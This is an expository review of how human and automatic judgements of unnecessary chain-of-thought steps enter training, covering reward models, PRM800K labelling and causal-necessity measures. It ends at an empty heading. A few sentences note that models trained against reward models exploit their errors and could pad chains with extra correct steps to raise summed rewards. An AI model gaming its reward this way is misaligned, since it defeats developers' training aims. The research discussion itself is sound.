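# Human Judgements of Which Reasoning Steps Are Necessary, and Their Use in Training Language Models

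## Chains of thought, reward models and where human judgement enters

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a chain of thought for a hard mathematics problem may run to more than ten thousand of them. Much of that text looks unnecessary to a reader, such as when the model repeats a check, restates the question, or starts on a second method after the first has worked. Because every token takes time and costs money to produce, researchers have looked for ways to tell which steps a model could have left out. One way is to ask people. Their judgements could then be used to train later models, in the hope that those models write fewer unnecessary steps.

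### Why models write long chains

Developers first train a language model to continue ordinary text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides later training into three kinds. Instruction tuning gives the model requests with good answers to imitate. Preference tuning shifts its style towards what people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the three, gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, and makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that ended in correct answers.

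The checking program compares a final number with an answer key, or runs code against tests. It typically awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that the reward does not depend on length, so a correct answer of 50 tokens gets the same reward as one of 2,000.

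That indifference explains why nothing shortens the chains, but not why they grow. They probably grow because longer attempts succeed more often on hard problems, so training for success also favours length. Thinking at length can improve accuracy. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy on a set of difficult puzzles and competition problems from 18.9 to 55.5 per cent.

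In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a small example of accuracy and length rising together. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by GRPO with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. Averaged over five benchmarks, the GRPO version was right 39.3 per cent of the time, compared with 34.4 per cent for the imitation version, and its responses were 43.9 per cent longer. *From Prolixity to Precision*, a blog post by the company Wand AI, reports that accurate responses tend to be shorter. Both findings can be true, because hard problems tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers. A correlation across problems is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the model wrote less on any one of them.

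### Questions that need no calculation

For most problems, it is hard to say whether a given step was needed, and a step can be unnecessary in one sense but not in another. To avoid this difficulty, Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, built GSM8K-Zero, a set of questions meant to need no working. They took grade-school word problems from GSM8K and removed the final question from each. ChatGPT then wrote a new question whose answer was a number already stated in the text. They kept the 2,978 problems, out of 3,500, for which GPT-4 gave that number. A hand check of 250 suggested that about 85 per cent of the problems they kept were sound.

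In one item, a sea monster eats a ship every hundred years. Each ship carries twice as many people as the one before, and the monster has eaten 847 people over three hundred years. The question is how many people it has eaten over three hundred years. ChatGPT set up a geometric series starting with one person on the first ship and arrived at roughly 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. GPT-4 calculated that the three ships carried 121, 242 and 484 people, then added these to get 847, the total already given in the item.

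Chiang and Lee used a pattern-matching rule that counted any response containing an arithmetic operator as redundant. The rule flagged 11.7 per cent of GPT-4's answers, 47.1 per cent of ChatGPT's, and more than 80 per cent of those from each of the three Llama-2 chat models. ChatGPT was right in 96.6 per cent of its answers without a calculation and 60.7 per cent of those with one, though the questions on which it calculated may also have been more confusing. When Chiang and Lee added a sentence allowing the model to skip the reasoning on simple questions, ChatGPT's share of redundant answers fell from 47.1 to 25.7 per cent, and the largest Llama-2 model's fell from 80.3 to 54.4 per cent.

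All of these models have since been superseded, but some newer ones still write long chains of thought for easy questions. Aggarwal and colleagues put together a later set of such questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a steel rod one metre long, and found that most thinking models used more than 1,300 tokens on each. Magistral Small averaged 3,303. But OpenAI's o3 used only 235 and its open model GPT-OSS-120B only 154, and both were about as accurate as any model tested, so models that can reason don't have to write long chains for easy questions. Switching thinking on in Qwen3-8B used 1,588 tokens a question and raised accuracy from 95.9 to 98.1 per cent.

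Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied harder material in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut the chains of six open models at successive points and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3 per cent of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, ranging from 41.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4 per cent for one of the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at the end of the chain was nine percentage points below the peak, though some of that gap is probably an artefact, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. They also located each peak afterwards from the whole curve, which is not available halfway through a chain. The 64.3 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit on what perfect stopping could save than to the share of words a sensible writer would have omitted.

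### From a judgement to a reward

Preference tuning is where human opinion has usually entered. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes as follows.

1. The developers sample outputs, usually two or more responses from a model to the same prompt.
2. People read the responses and record which one they prefer.
3. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. A reward model is itself usually a language model, with its last layer changed so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response.
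4. They train the original model against the reward model. The original model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The third step needs a rule that connects a choice between two texts to a score for each. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the response that the annotator chose, $y_r$ for the one that the annotator rejected, and $r$ for the reward model's score. The probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is then

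$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a chance of about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs.

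Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the method fixes no absolute scale, because only the difference between scores appears in the formula. When the texts are chains of thought, an annotator's preference for the less wasteful of two wasteful chains therefore doesn't show whether either was acceptable or which steps were wasteful. It also doesn't show the reason for the choice. The annotator may have preferred the shorter chain because it was short, because it was clearer, or because the longer one contained a slip.

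The reward model also only approximates the judgements of the people whose choices it was trained on, and a language model trained against it will exploit its errors. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems with RLHF. Chiang and Lee suspected that this bias caused the needless arithmetic in GSM8K-Zero. They had no access to the companies' reward models, so they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to choose between a long answer full of calculation and a one-line correct answer. Both models chose the long answer when it was right. When it was wrong, ChatGPT still chose it, and GPT-4 did so in 34 per cent of cases. No human annotators made these comparisons, and the only human readers, Chiang and Lee themselves, found it hard to locate the answer in the long versions. Their result makes the suspicion plausible but does not show that human annotators had rewarded the padding.

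### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for steps

RLHF usually scores a response as a whole, as does a program that checks the final answer. Researchers call this an outcome reward. A process reward scores each step in the chain, where a step can be a sentence, a line, a paragraph, or a call to an outside tool. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) compares the two. With an outcome reward, training maximises the expected value of $R(x,y)$, a single number given at the last token. With process rewards, it maximises the expected value of the sum $\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$, which has one term for each of the $K$ steps.

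An outcome reward does not distinguish useful steps from useless ones. If a chain of forty steps ends in the right answer, all forty receive credit, including any that did nothing. Scoring each step could in principle separate them. But if the scores are summed and every correct step receives a positive score, a model can raise its total by writing more correct steps, whether or not they are needed.

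Step scores usually come from a process reward model, which learns from labelled steps. Lambert explains that the common three-way scheme labels correct steps 1, neutral steps 0 and incorrect steps −1. The neutral label covers steps that are acceptable but make no progress, and *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for process reward models, observes that this label often corresponds to redundant steps. People who label steps this way are therefore judging efficiency, even when the project's aim is to catch errors.

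Human labels of this kind are expensive, so many projects generate labels automatically, usually by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an attempt with about 500,000 problems. The resulting reward models were not noticeably better than one trained on human labels, and they were markedly worse at identifying wrong steps. The comparison concerned errors, so the result may not hold for redundancy.

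The boundaries of a step are also partly arbitrary. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* splits chains at blank lines, whereas *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits them by a token budget. Two studies can therefore report different numbers of redundant steps in the same text. Step scores also may not make good rewards. Liu and colleagues report that outcome rewards can beat them in reinforcement learning, because noisy step scores give the model more errors to exploit.

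### Who judges efficiency

A person or another model can judge whether reasoning was efficient, or an automatic measure can replace the judge. The simplest measure is the token count, and its simplest use is a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the count rises. Other measures are based on how the text affects the answer. *Stepwise Penalization*, for example, scores a step by how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

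Some studies use another model to judge the chain. In *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues), a language model rates how concise a chain is, and the rating becomes the reward. *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find the point at which a correct answer first appears. For nine of the eleven models examined, that point came after 44 to 53 per cent of the tokens. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) uses a model to mark which earlier steps each step depends on, and a panel of three other models to check those marks.

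In work from 2025 and 2026, the most common judge is an automatic measure, above all the token count. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, in a discussion of length penalties, calls explicit reward shaping the most direct and widely used remedy for long chains. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) puts reinforcement learning with length rewards first among four main approaches, and Wang and colleagues also describe a length-related reward as the common strategy. These are descriptions by people working in the field, and nobody seems to have published a count by type of judge.

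A paper that uses the word "preference" does not necessarily draw on human judgement. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on preferences obtained by ranking a model's own chains purely by length. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) uses continuations it has verified to learn a preference between carrying on and concluding. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, lists shorter reasoning under "human-preferred" patterns, but that heading alone does not mean that anyone asked people.

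Three searches of a large preprint archive and one of the wider web found no published system that rewards short reasoning directly from human preferences, but they may have missed some, and companies do not publish everything they do. The nearest case is the conciseness reward model of Wang and colleagues, who considered human annotators and decided against them. They argue that good preference data costs too much and that annotators may lack the expertise, have no common principle for scoring, and disagree with one another. Instead, one Qwen model wrote a concise and a padded version of each solution, and a second scored both for conciseness from 0.1 to 1. Wang and colleagues kept only the concise versions with high scores and the padded ones with low scores, 65,878 samples in all, and trained a smaller model to reproduce the scores. This filter removed the cases on which the two models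 disagreed, where a human opinion would have been most informative.

Cost is a fair reason for the substitution, but Wang and colleagues do not measure whether people are too inconsistent. Another survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), argues that human preference must be part of the design of such systems and leaves the standards for it to future research. Its example is a specialised question in medicine, finance or law that looks simple to an expert. The model could skip a step, but a reader without the background may not be able to follow the answer without it.

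## What it means for a reasoning step to be unnecessary

People who mark the unnecessary steps in a chain of thought have to decide whether they mean unnecessary for the proof, for the model that wrote the step, or for a reader. Even in a school arithmetic problem, a step can be necessary for one of these and not for another. Lee and Yu (2026) note in *Valid ≠ Necessary* that there is rarely one correct account of which steps in a chain were necessary, and that human judgements of this are often subjective. Some of that subjectivity probably arises because people mean different things by "necessary".

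### Four tests

A step is logically necessary if the derivation of the answer uses its result. A reader can apply this test by working backwards from the answer, marking every step whose result is used by the answer or by a step already marked. The unmarked steps are redundant. Whether a step is necessary in this sense depends only on the text of the chain, not on which model wrote it.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) shows that a reasoning step can be valid without being useful. It treats chains of thought as formal proofs. On problems that required five deductions about invented categories, 93.2 per cent of the steps were strictly valid. Larger models wrote fewer invalid steps, but their valid steps were not always useful. In 2.4 per cent of steps, the model combined several deductions, as people do when they talk through an argument, so a proof can also depend on a result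 that is never written as a separate step.

A step is causally necessary for a particular model if that model would have been less likely to reach the answer without it. Establishing this requires changing the text and running the model again, because readers can't tell from the text alone.

A step makes progress if the annotator judges that it is correct and moves the solution forward. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, call a step redundant if it is valid but doesn't help solve the problem. This corresponds to the neutral label in PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. They found redundant steps harder to identify than mistakes, which they attributed to the ambiguity of redundancy.

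Lee and Yu tried to remove the ambiguity by inserting redundant steps into worked solutions to GSM8K problems. They used five kinds: exact repeats, paraphrases, breakdowns of one step into several tiny ones, circular arguments, and true but irrelevant remarks. GPT-4o wrote all but the repeats, with instructions that an inserted step must not take the reasoning further than the step it was attached to. They then checked 120 insertions by hand. All 30 circular arguments and 29 of the 30 irrelevant remarks passed, but 4 of the 30 breakdowns failed, mostly because the original step was a single equation that could not be divided without adding something new.

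A reader needs a step if they could not follow or check the solution without it. Different readers need different steps, so an instruction to mark steps that "the reader" does not need is incomplete unless it describes that reader.

### Two measures of causal necessity

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt a definition from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Take a chain $S$ that gave the correct answer $y$ to a question $q$. Replace step $s_t$ with an incorrect or corrupted version $\bar{s}_t$, keep the steps before it, and let the model write new steps $s'_{>t}$ after it. The probability of necessity is the chance that the altered chain ends in a wrong answer:

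$$PN(S,\bar{s}_t,q) = P\big(A_{do(s_{<t},\,\bar{s}_t,\,s'_{>t})} \neq y \;\big|\; A = y,\, S,\, q\big).$$

Here $A$ is the answer, and $do$ means the experimenter inserts the altered step into the text regardless of what the model would have written there. A value near 1 means the answer almost always changes when the step is altered.

To estimate this, Yu and colleagues have a model write $k$ alternative continuations. A checking model gives each a score $v_i$ for soundness, and the estimate is $1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i v_i$. They keep a step only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. On GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-72B, one version of this pruning, with models making all the judgements, cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90 to 97 per cent.

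The definition puts an error into the chain, which measures how much harm an error would do at that point. In the procedure, the model instead writes a different step, which may be sound, and continues without reusing the original. This measures whether the model had another route to the answer. Both methods discard the original later steps, so on a problem that the model usually gets wrong, most new continuations will fail and almost every step will look necessary.

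Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid that last difficulty by comparing fresh continuations with fresh continuations. Their measure comes from reinforcement learning. Write $s$ for the question and all the steps so far, and $a$ for the next step. $V(s)$ is the probability that the model earns the reward if it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability once $a$ is in place. The advantage of the step is

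$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct or, in the version Du and colleagues mostly use, if it matches the original chain's answer. They estimate each probability from 50 continuations, and call a step consequential if they can be confident that its advantage is above 0.1 or below -0.1. In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, about 2 per cent of steps were consequential.

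The rarity follows partly from arithmetic. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the next position in the chain, so the advantages of all the steps add up to the last value minus the first. If a model would have been right 99 per cent of the time before it wrote anything, the advantages of the steps in a correct solution add up to only 0.01. Du and colleagues' results fit this. Responses to the hard AIME competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, and responses to the easier GSM8K problems did so less often.

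### The Boolean case

A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of about zero. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a Boolean expression such as "(true or false) and (not false)". The derivation has to establish that "true or false" is true, so the step that does this is logically necessary. But a strong model gets the right answer from any point in the chain. If the experimenter cuts the text just before that step, the model writes the step again, so $V$ and $Q$ are both about 1 and the advantage is about zero.

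The reason is that $V(s)$ averages over everything the model might write next, including $a$ itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes $a$ next, and $\bar{Q}$ its average chance of success after any other next step. Then $V(s) = p\,Q(s,a) + (1-p)\,\bar{Q}$, and subtracting this from $Q(s,a)$ gives

$$A(s,a) = (1-p)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}\big).$$

Suppose that the model writes the step 95 per cent of the time, and that it succeeds 98 per cent of the time after the step and 40 per cent of the time after anything else. Writing the step instead of something else raises the chance of success by 0.58, but the advantage is 0.05 × 0.58, or about 0.03. Du and colleagues call the 0.58 difference the leave-one-out advantage. They did not measure it, because it is hard to say when two differently worded steps count as different.

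They do not consider the zero a flaw, since the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the model's answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to find turning points, but misleading if the aim is to find steps to train away. The step scores zero because the model can be relied on to write it. If training made the model stop writing it, $p$ would fall and the advantage would rise.

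### Twelve pens

Suppose that pens cost 2 pounds for three, and the question is what twelve cost. A model writes six steps:

1. Three pens cost 2 pounds, and I need the cost of twelve.
2. 12 / 3 = 4, so that is four sets of three.
3. 4 × 2 = 8.
4. Check: 8 / 2 = 4, and 4 × 3 = 12, which is right.
5. Another way: one pen costs 2/3 of a pound, and 12 × 2/3 = 8.
6. The answer is 8 pounds.

The table applies the four tests, with advantages invented for illustration. The strong model almost always gets such sums right. The weaker model has a 60 per cent chance of being right before it writes anything, and its chance after each step is 72, 90, 97, 99, 96 and 100 per cent. The reader is a child who is learning about proportions and has the question in front of her.

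| Step | Logically necessary | Advantage, strong model | Advantage, weaker model | Makes progress | Child needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate | No | About 0 | +0.12 | No | No |
| 2. 12 / 3 = 4 | Yes | About 0 | +0.18 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. 4 × 2 = 8 | Yes | About 0 | +0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Reverse the sum | No | About 0 | +0.02 | Disputable | Yes, if she cannot check it herself |
| 5. Unit price | No | About 0 | −0.03 | No | No |
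| 6. Answer | Yes | About 0 | +0.04 | Yes | Yes |

No two columns agree on every step. For the strong model, no step in the chain affects the answer, including the two lines that do the sum. For the weaker model, by Du and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, the restatement affects the answer and the multiplication does not, although the derivation uses the multiplication and not the restatement. The unit price does slight harm, because a model that rounds two thirds to 0.67 gets 8.04, which may lower its confidence in 8. An adult who can do the sum in her head needs only the answer.

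The probability of necessity gives different results again. If the experimenter corrupts the restatement so that three pens cost 3 pounds, the model may well answer 12, and the restatement then looks necessary even though a strong model would have done just as well without it. If the model instead has to replace 12 / 3 = 4 with some other step, it can go straight to the unit price and still reach 8, so the central step of the solution looks unnecessary.

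### Hard cases

Steps 3 and 5 raise an old problem about causes, because each is enough on its own to give 8. Deleting only one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes steps one at a time could mark both as safe to delete. Advantage gives most of the credit to whichever step comes first, so the other step would get most of it if the model had started with the unit price.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem by measuring each step's effect twice. They change the numbers in a step slightly, have the model answer immediately, and record how much its confidence in its original answer changes. Then they repeat the comparison with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. The first comparison tests whether the step is needed when the earlier steps are intact, and the second tests whether it can support the answer when they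 are not. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. The unit price would have almost no effect while the earlier 8 is intact, but could have a large one once the earlier working is wrong. Even on this more generous measure, about 35 per cent of the steps that the large open model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a set of competition-style problems scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues warn that the method may not capture every causal pathway, so a low score does not prove that a step did nothing.

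In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier working but left a correct self-check in place. Sometimes the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it ignored the check and gave a wrong one. So two checks that find no error can read equally well even though the model uses only one of them. Du and colleagues describe a similar pair in a geometry problem. In one step, the model raised the possibility of a mistake in the setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. In a later, similar-looking step, it reconsidered the coordinates of one point and found a sign error, and its chance rose from about 52 to about 94 per cent. These examples don't show how often human readers could tell such steps apart.

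Whether the steps in an abandoned approach were necessary depends largely on the question. Suppose a model is factorising 221 and tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 before finding that 13 × 17 works. The derivation needs all of the failed divisions if the question was to find the smallest prime factor, but none of them if it was to write 221 as a product of two smaller numbers. They may be causally useful in both cases, since a model that has just ruled out 7 is less likely to try it again. For the product question, an annotator judging progress could reasonably count the failed divisions as progress or not, because eliminating an option narrows the search without adding a line to the solution.

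Restating the problem may help the model but not the reader, who already has the problem on the page. The model generates each token from the text so far, so a fresh statement of the goal may keep it from answering a slightly different question. Three of the four tests would count the restatement as redundant, and Lee and Yu's paraphrases are redundant by construction, but removing it could make a weak model answer fewer long problems correctly.

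### Hindsight and foresight

A step can be a good choice when the model writes it and still turn out to be wasted, because only someone reading the finished chain can see how it ended.

Suppose a model works on 100 problems like the one about the pens, and after step 3 it has the right answer to 90 of them. Suppose also that a check repairs 8 of the 10 wrong answers and never spoils a right one. A model that always checks will get 98 right, but in 92 cases the check will find no error. An annotator who marks those 92 checks as unnecessary will be correct in the sense that deleting any of them would leave the answer unchanged. But the model can't tell in advance which checks will find an error, so if training on those labels teaches it to stop checking, it will get 8 fewer answers right in every 100.

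Some steps can be judged poor choices without knowing how the solution ends. Reversing the sum again after it has come out right would probably miss the same two errors. Working out the unit price is easier to justify, because a different method might catch them. Sometimes a model tries a step that is unlikely to work and it succeeds, so the answer depends on a step that was a poor choice when the model took it.

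Advantage still involves some hindsight, because it averages over what the model might write next but takes the text so far as given, including any mistake in it. Checking gains 0.8 on average over stopping when the working is wrong, but nothing when the 8 is already right, however sensible the check was. Over the hundred problems, the average gain is 0.08 per check, so the model should skip a check if the penalty for its extra tokens is greater than 0.08 of a correct answer. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward does this averaging on its own because it trains on many problems that look alike to the model, whereas a human label covers only one finished chain. Annotators could come closer by judging each step before they read on, though they would still have to guess how often such a step helps.

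### Should a step go unrewarded if the answer did not depend on it?

A common argument for training on redundancy labels is that a step should not be rewarded if the answer would have been the same without it. The full argument has four premises.

1. Without the step, the model would have reached the same answer.
2. If so, the step contributed nothing to the answer.
3. A chain of thought has no value apart from its contribution to the answer.
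4. A reward should go only to steps that contributed something of value.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from experiments that delete or shorten steps. Lee and Yu compress a chain, remove the final result, and have the model work out the answer from what remains. If the model still reaches the answer, they count this as evidence that the removed steps were not essential. Because a capable model can redo a missing step, as in the Boolean case, they also tested random deletions, and accuracy did not hold up at comparable levels of compression. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. These results are good evidence that the steps selected for removal mattered less than average, but weaker evidence about any single step. Lee and Yu's method also mostly rewrites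 steps in a shorter form, so much of the content was still there when the model answered.

Premise 2 fails whenever two steps would each have been enough. A defender of the argument can respond by rewarding only the smallest set of steps that supports the answer. For the pens, that could be the division and the multiplication, or the unit price, which is shorter. The argument provides no basis for choosing between the shorter set and the one the model used, and a child might well find the longer one easier.

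Premise 3 leaves out readers, who may want to check the reasoning or learn from it. The model can write a separate explanation after it finishes thinking, which would help readers understand the solution without requiring the chain itself to serve them. This is less useful to readers who want to know how the model reached the solution, because the explanation may leave out steps the model took.

Premise 4 treats a reward as recognition for what a step achieved, but in training a reward changes what the model does next time. The checks that found nothing didn't help with their own problems, yet they were still worth having. The defender can answer that training averages over many problems, so checking will be rewarded through the cases where it helps. That is true when the reward depends on the final answer, but not when a judge penalizes each fruitless check separately, because the example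 above has 92 fruitless checks and only 8 that helped.

Withholding a reward differs little in practice from imposing a penalty. Only relative scores matter under GRPO, so a response that misses a reward the others received becomes less likely, much as if it had been penalised. The argument is safest for exact repetition, where a second copy of a sentence adds nothing to the derivation and seldom helps a reader. Even then, someone would have to run the model without the copy to know that it had not helped.

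## How people label single steps

Projects that have people label steps seldom ask whether a step was necessary, but they ask similar questions, such as whether it makes progress or helps to reach the right answer. The meaning of the labels also depends on task design, including what the annotator sees, how much text counts as one step, and when the annotator stops labelling a solution.

### The three labels in PRM800K

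The usual starting point is PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on steps in mathematics solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected it for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, to train a process reward model to pick out correct solutions to problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions. They were looking for mistakes, so any information the labels contain about unnecessary steps is incidental.

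A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step to a line. Annotators read the lines in order and gave each one of three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets all the conditions for neutral and also progresses towards the solution.
- **Negative:** any other step.

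Positive steps differ from neutral ones only in making progress, so the distinction between them corresponds to the test of progress, one of the four tests in the previous section. But Lightman and colleagues also describe the neutral label more loosely, as covering ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. A misleading step is worse than one that merely makes no progress. This difference matters to anyone who treats neutral labels as marking redundant steps, as Xia and colleagues did when they trained their model ReasonEval on PRM800K.

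OpenAI published the data in a repository that includes one labelled solution with comments. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The model's first line restates the goal, and the annotator rated it 0, the code for neutral. According to a comment, the line isn't incorrect but makes no progress. The second line proposes factorising both numbers into primes and looking for shared factors. The annotator also rated this 0, although the rest of the solution follows this method. The third line gives the factorisation of 200,000 as 2<sup>9</sup> × 5<sup>4</sup> instead of 2<sup>6</sup> × 5<sup>5</sup>, and the annotator rated it −1.

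Because computations must be easy to verify, a line that compresses several calculations into one can be labelled negative even if its result is right. The blogger xlinker1 has posted what appears to be a copy of the instructions for the main part of the project, which name the labels Great, Okay and Bad. If the copy is accurate, annotators were to allow about 30 seconds for checking a step, and to mark it Bad if they felt they needed pencil and paper. Requiring easily checked steps helps readers follow the work, but a model trained on the labels could lose reward for leaving out intermediate lines, which is a problem if the aim is to shorten its chains of reasoning.

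### What annotators know about the solution

Lightman and colleagues showed annotators the correct final answer but no worked solution. They withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing annotators towards one path, and supplied the answer because it sometimes helped annotators clear up their own misunderstandings.

The choice matters even more for redundancy than for errors, because a step that belongs to a different method can look superfluous beside a reference solution. This can happen in the earlier *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which lists nine kinds of error in step-by-step reasoning and reports expert judgements of where they occur in chains written by models. Two of the nine concern waste. *Redundancy* means the explanation contains information which may be true but "is not required to answer the question". *Repetition* means a step paraphrases something from an earlier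 step.

The redundancy category comes closest to the test of logical necessity, because judges apply it according to what the answer requires, not whether the writer was making progress. A separate category for repetition is useful because PRM800K's scheme has only the neutral label for both repetition and redundancy. The boundary between redundancy and *hallucination* is less clear. Golovneva and colleagues count information as hallucination if it is absent from the problem and is either wrong or irrelevant, so a judge could put a true but irrelevant fact in either category.

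They also built an automatic score for redundancy, which does use a reference solution. Write $h_1,\dots,h_N$ for the steps of the model's chain and $r_1,\dots,r_K$ for those of the reference. A program turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar two such lists are by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The score is

$$\min_{i}\; \frac{1+\max_{j}\cos(h_i, r_j)}{2}.$$

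For each step in the chain, the program finds the most similar step in the reference, and the chain's score is that of its worst-matched step. A low score means that at least one step resembles nothing in the reference. Writing the same reference step three times would not lower the score, so repetition needs a separate measure. If the reference for the twelve pens divides them into four sets of three, a solution that goes straight to the price of one pen may score badly, although every line in it is needed. The expert judges' category, as defined, does not penalize a needed step for differing from a reference, though a judge who has just read one worked solution could make a similar mistake.

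### When the task stops

Lightman and colleagues collected about 5 per cent of their labels in a first phase, in which annotators worked through each solution alongside the model. Annotators rated several candidates for each next step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none were positive. If every candidate was negative, annotators could write the step themselves.

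The solutions often got stuck in what Lightman and colleagues call "endless sequences" of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made frustratingly slow progress. Annotators spent much of their time supervising long, uninteresting solutions. Each step was acceptable on its own, and the lack of progress became visible only over several steps. A neutral label does not record how many neutral steps came before it.

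In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and annotators stopped labelling each solution at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping there. First, they were comparing step labels with rewards based only on the final result, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given step labels a larger advantage. Both kinds of supervision show that every step of a correct solution is correct, so stopping early meant that step labels added only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one. Second, stopping kept the amount of human work similar for both, because deciding whether a solution is correct without an answer to check against requires looking for its first mistake.

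Both reasons make sense for a study of errors, but the rule leaves out many labels that a study of unnecessary steps would need. In OpenAI's example, the model wrote 16 lines and the annotator labelled three of them, plus four alternatives to the faulty third line. Three of the 13 unlabelled lines work out how many times 3, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 divide 20!. Those lines are correct, but they cannot affect the answer because 200,000 has no prime factors except 2 and 5. They are probably the clearest redundant steps in the solution.

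Lightman and colleagues' choice of solutions widens the gap. In each of ten rounds, they gave annotators the incorrect solutions that their current reward model rated most highly, because they expected labels on these to improve the model most. Only 13.2 per cent of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer. The data therefore contain few complete, correct solutions in which annotators could mark a second check or an unneeded alternative method after the answer.

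The quality checks also concerned errors. Before joining the second phase, annotators labelled 30 test solutions in which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect, and they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time. Lightman and colleagues describe this as a check on whether people consistently marked those steps as incorrect, so someone with an unusual idea of what counts as progress could have passed.

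Counting neutral steps as good or as bad made little difference when the labels were used. Lightman and colleagues had their reward model choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, scoring each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were good. The model chose a correct solution 78.2 per cent of the time when neutral steps counted as good, and 77.4 per cent when they counted as bad. With the lowest step score in place of the product, the figures were 77.6 and 77.8 per cent. They settled on counting neutral steps as good and multiplying. These results are little guide to whether the labels could help to shorten a chain, since the task was only to find correct answers. They note that multiplying slightly disfavours solutions with more steps, but this penalty does not depend on whether a step is necessary, since any step scored at 0.98 lowers the product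 by 2 per cent.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later project, used a model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to label steps in subjects such as law and biology. Its rubric, inspired by Lightman and colleagues' definitions, has the categories GOOD, OK and BAD, but the project discarded the OK label. An OK step is correct and verifiable but unnecessary or redundant, or makes some progress without a decisive advance. The rubric shares several phrases with xlinker1's copy of the OpenAI instructions, which is some evidence that the copy is faithful.

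But the model returned only the position of the first BAD step. Zeng and colleagues then labelled every step before it 1 and the step itself −1, and discarded the rest. GOOD and OK steps both became 1, so the finished data doesn't show which steps the model classed as redundant. A manual check for errors in chains from 30 questions agreed with the model on 83 per cent of the chains it had passed and 70 per cent of those it had faulted.

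### Labelling past the first error

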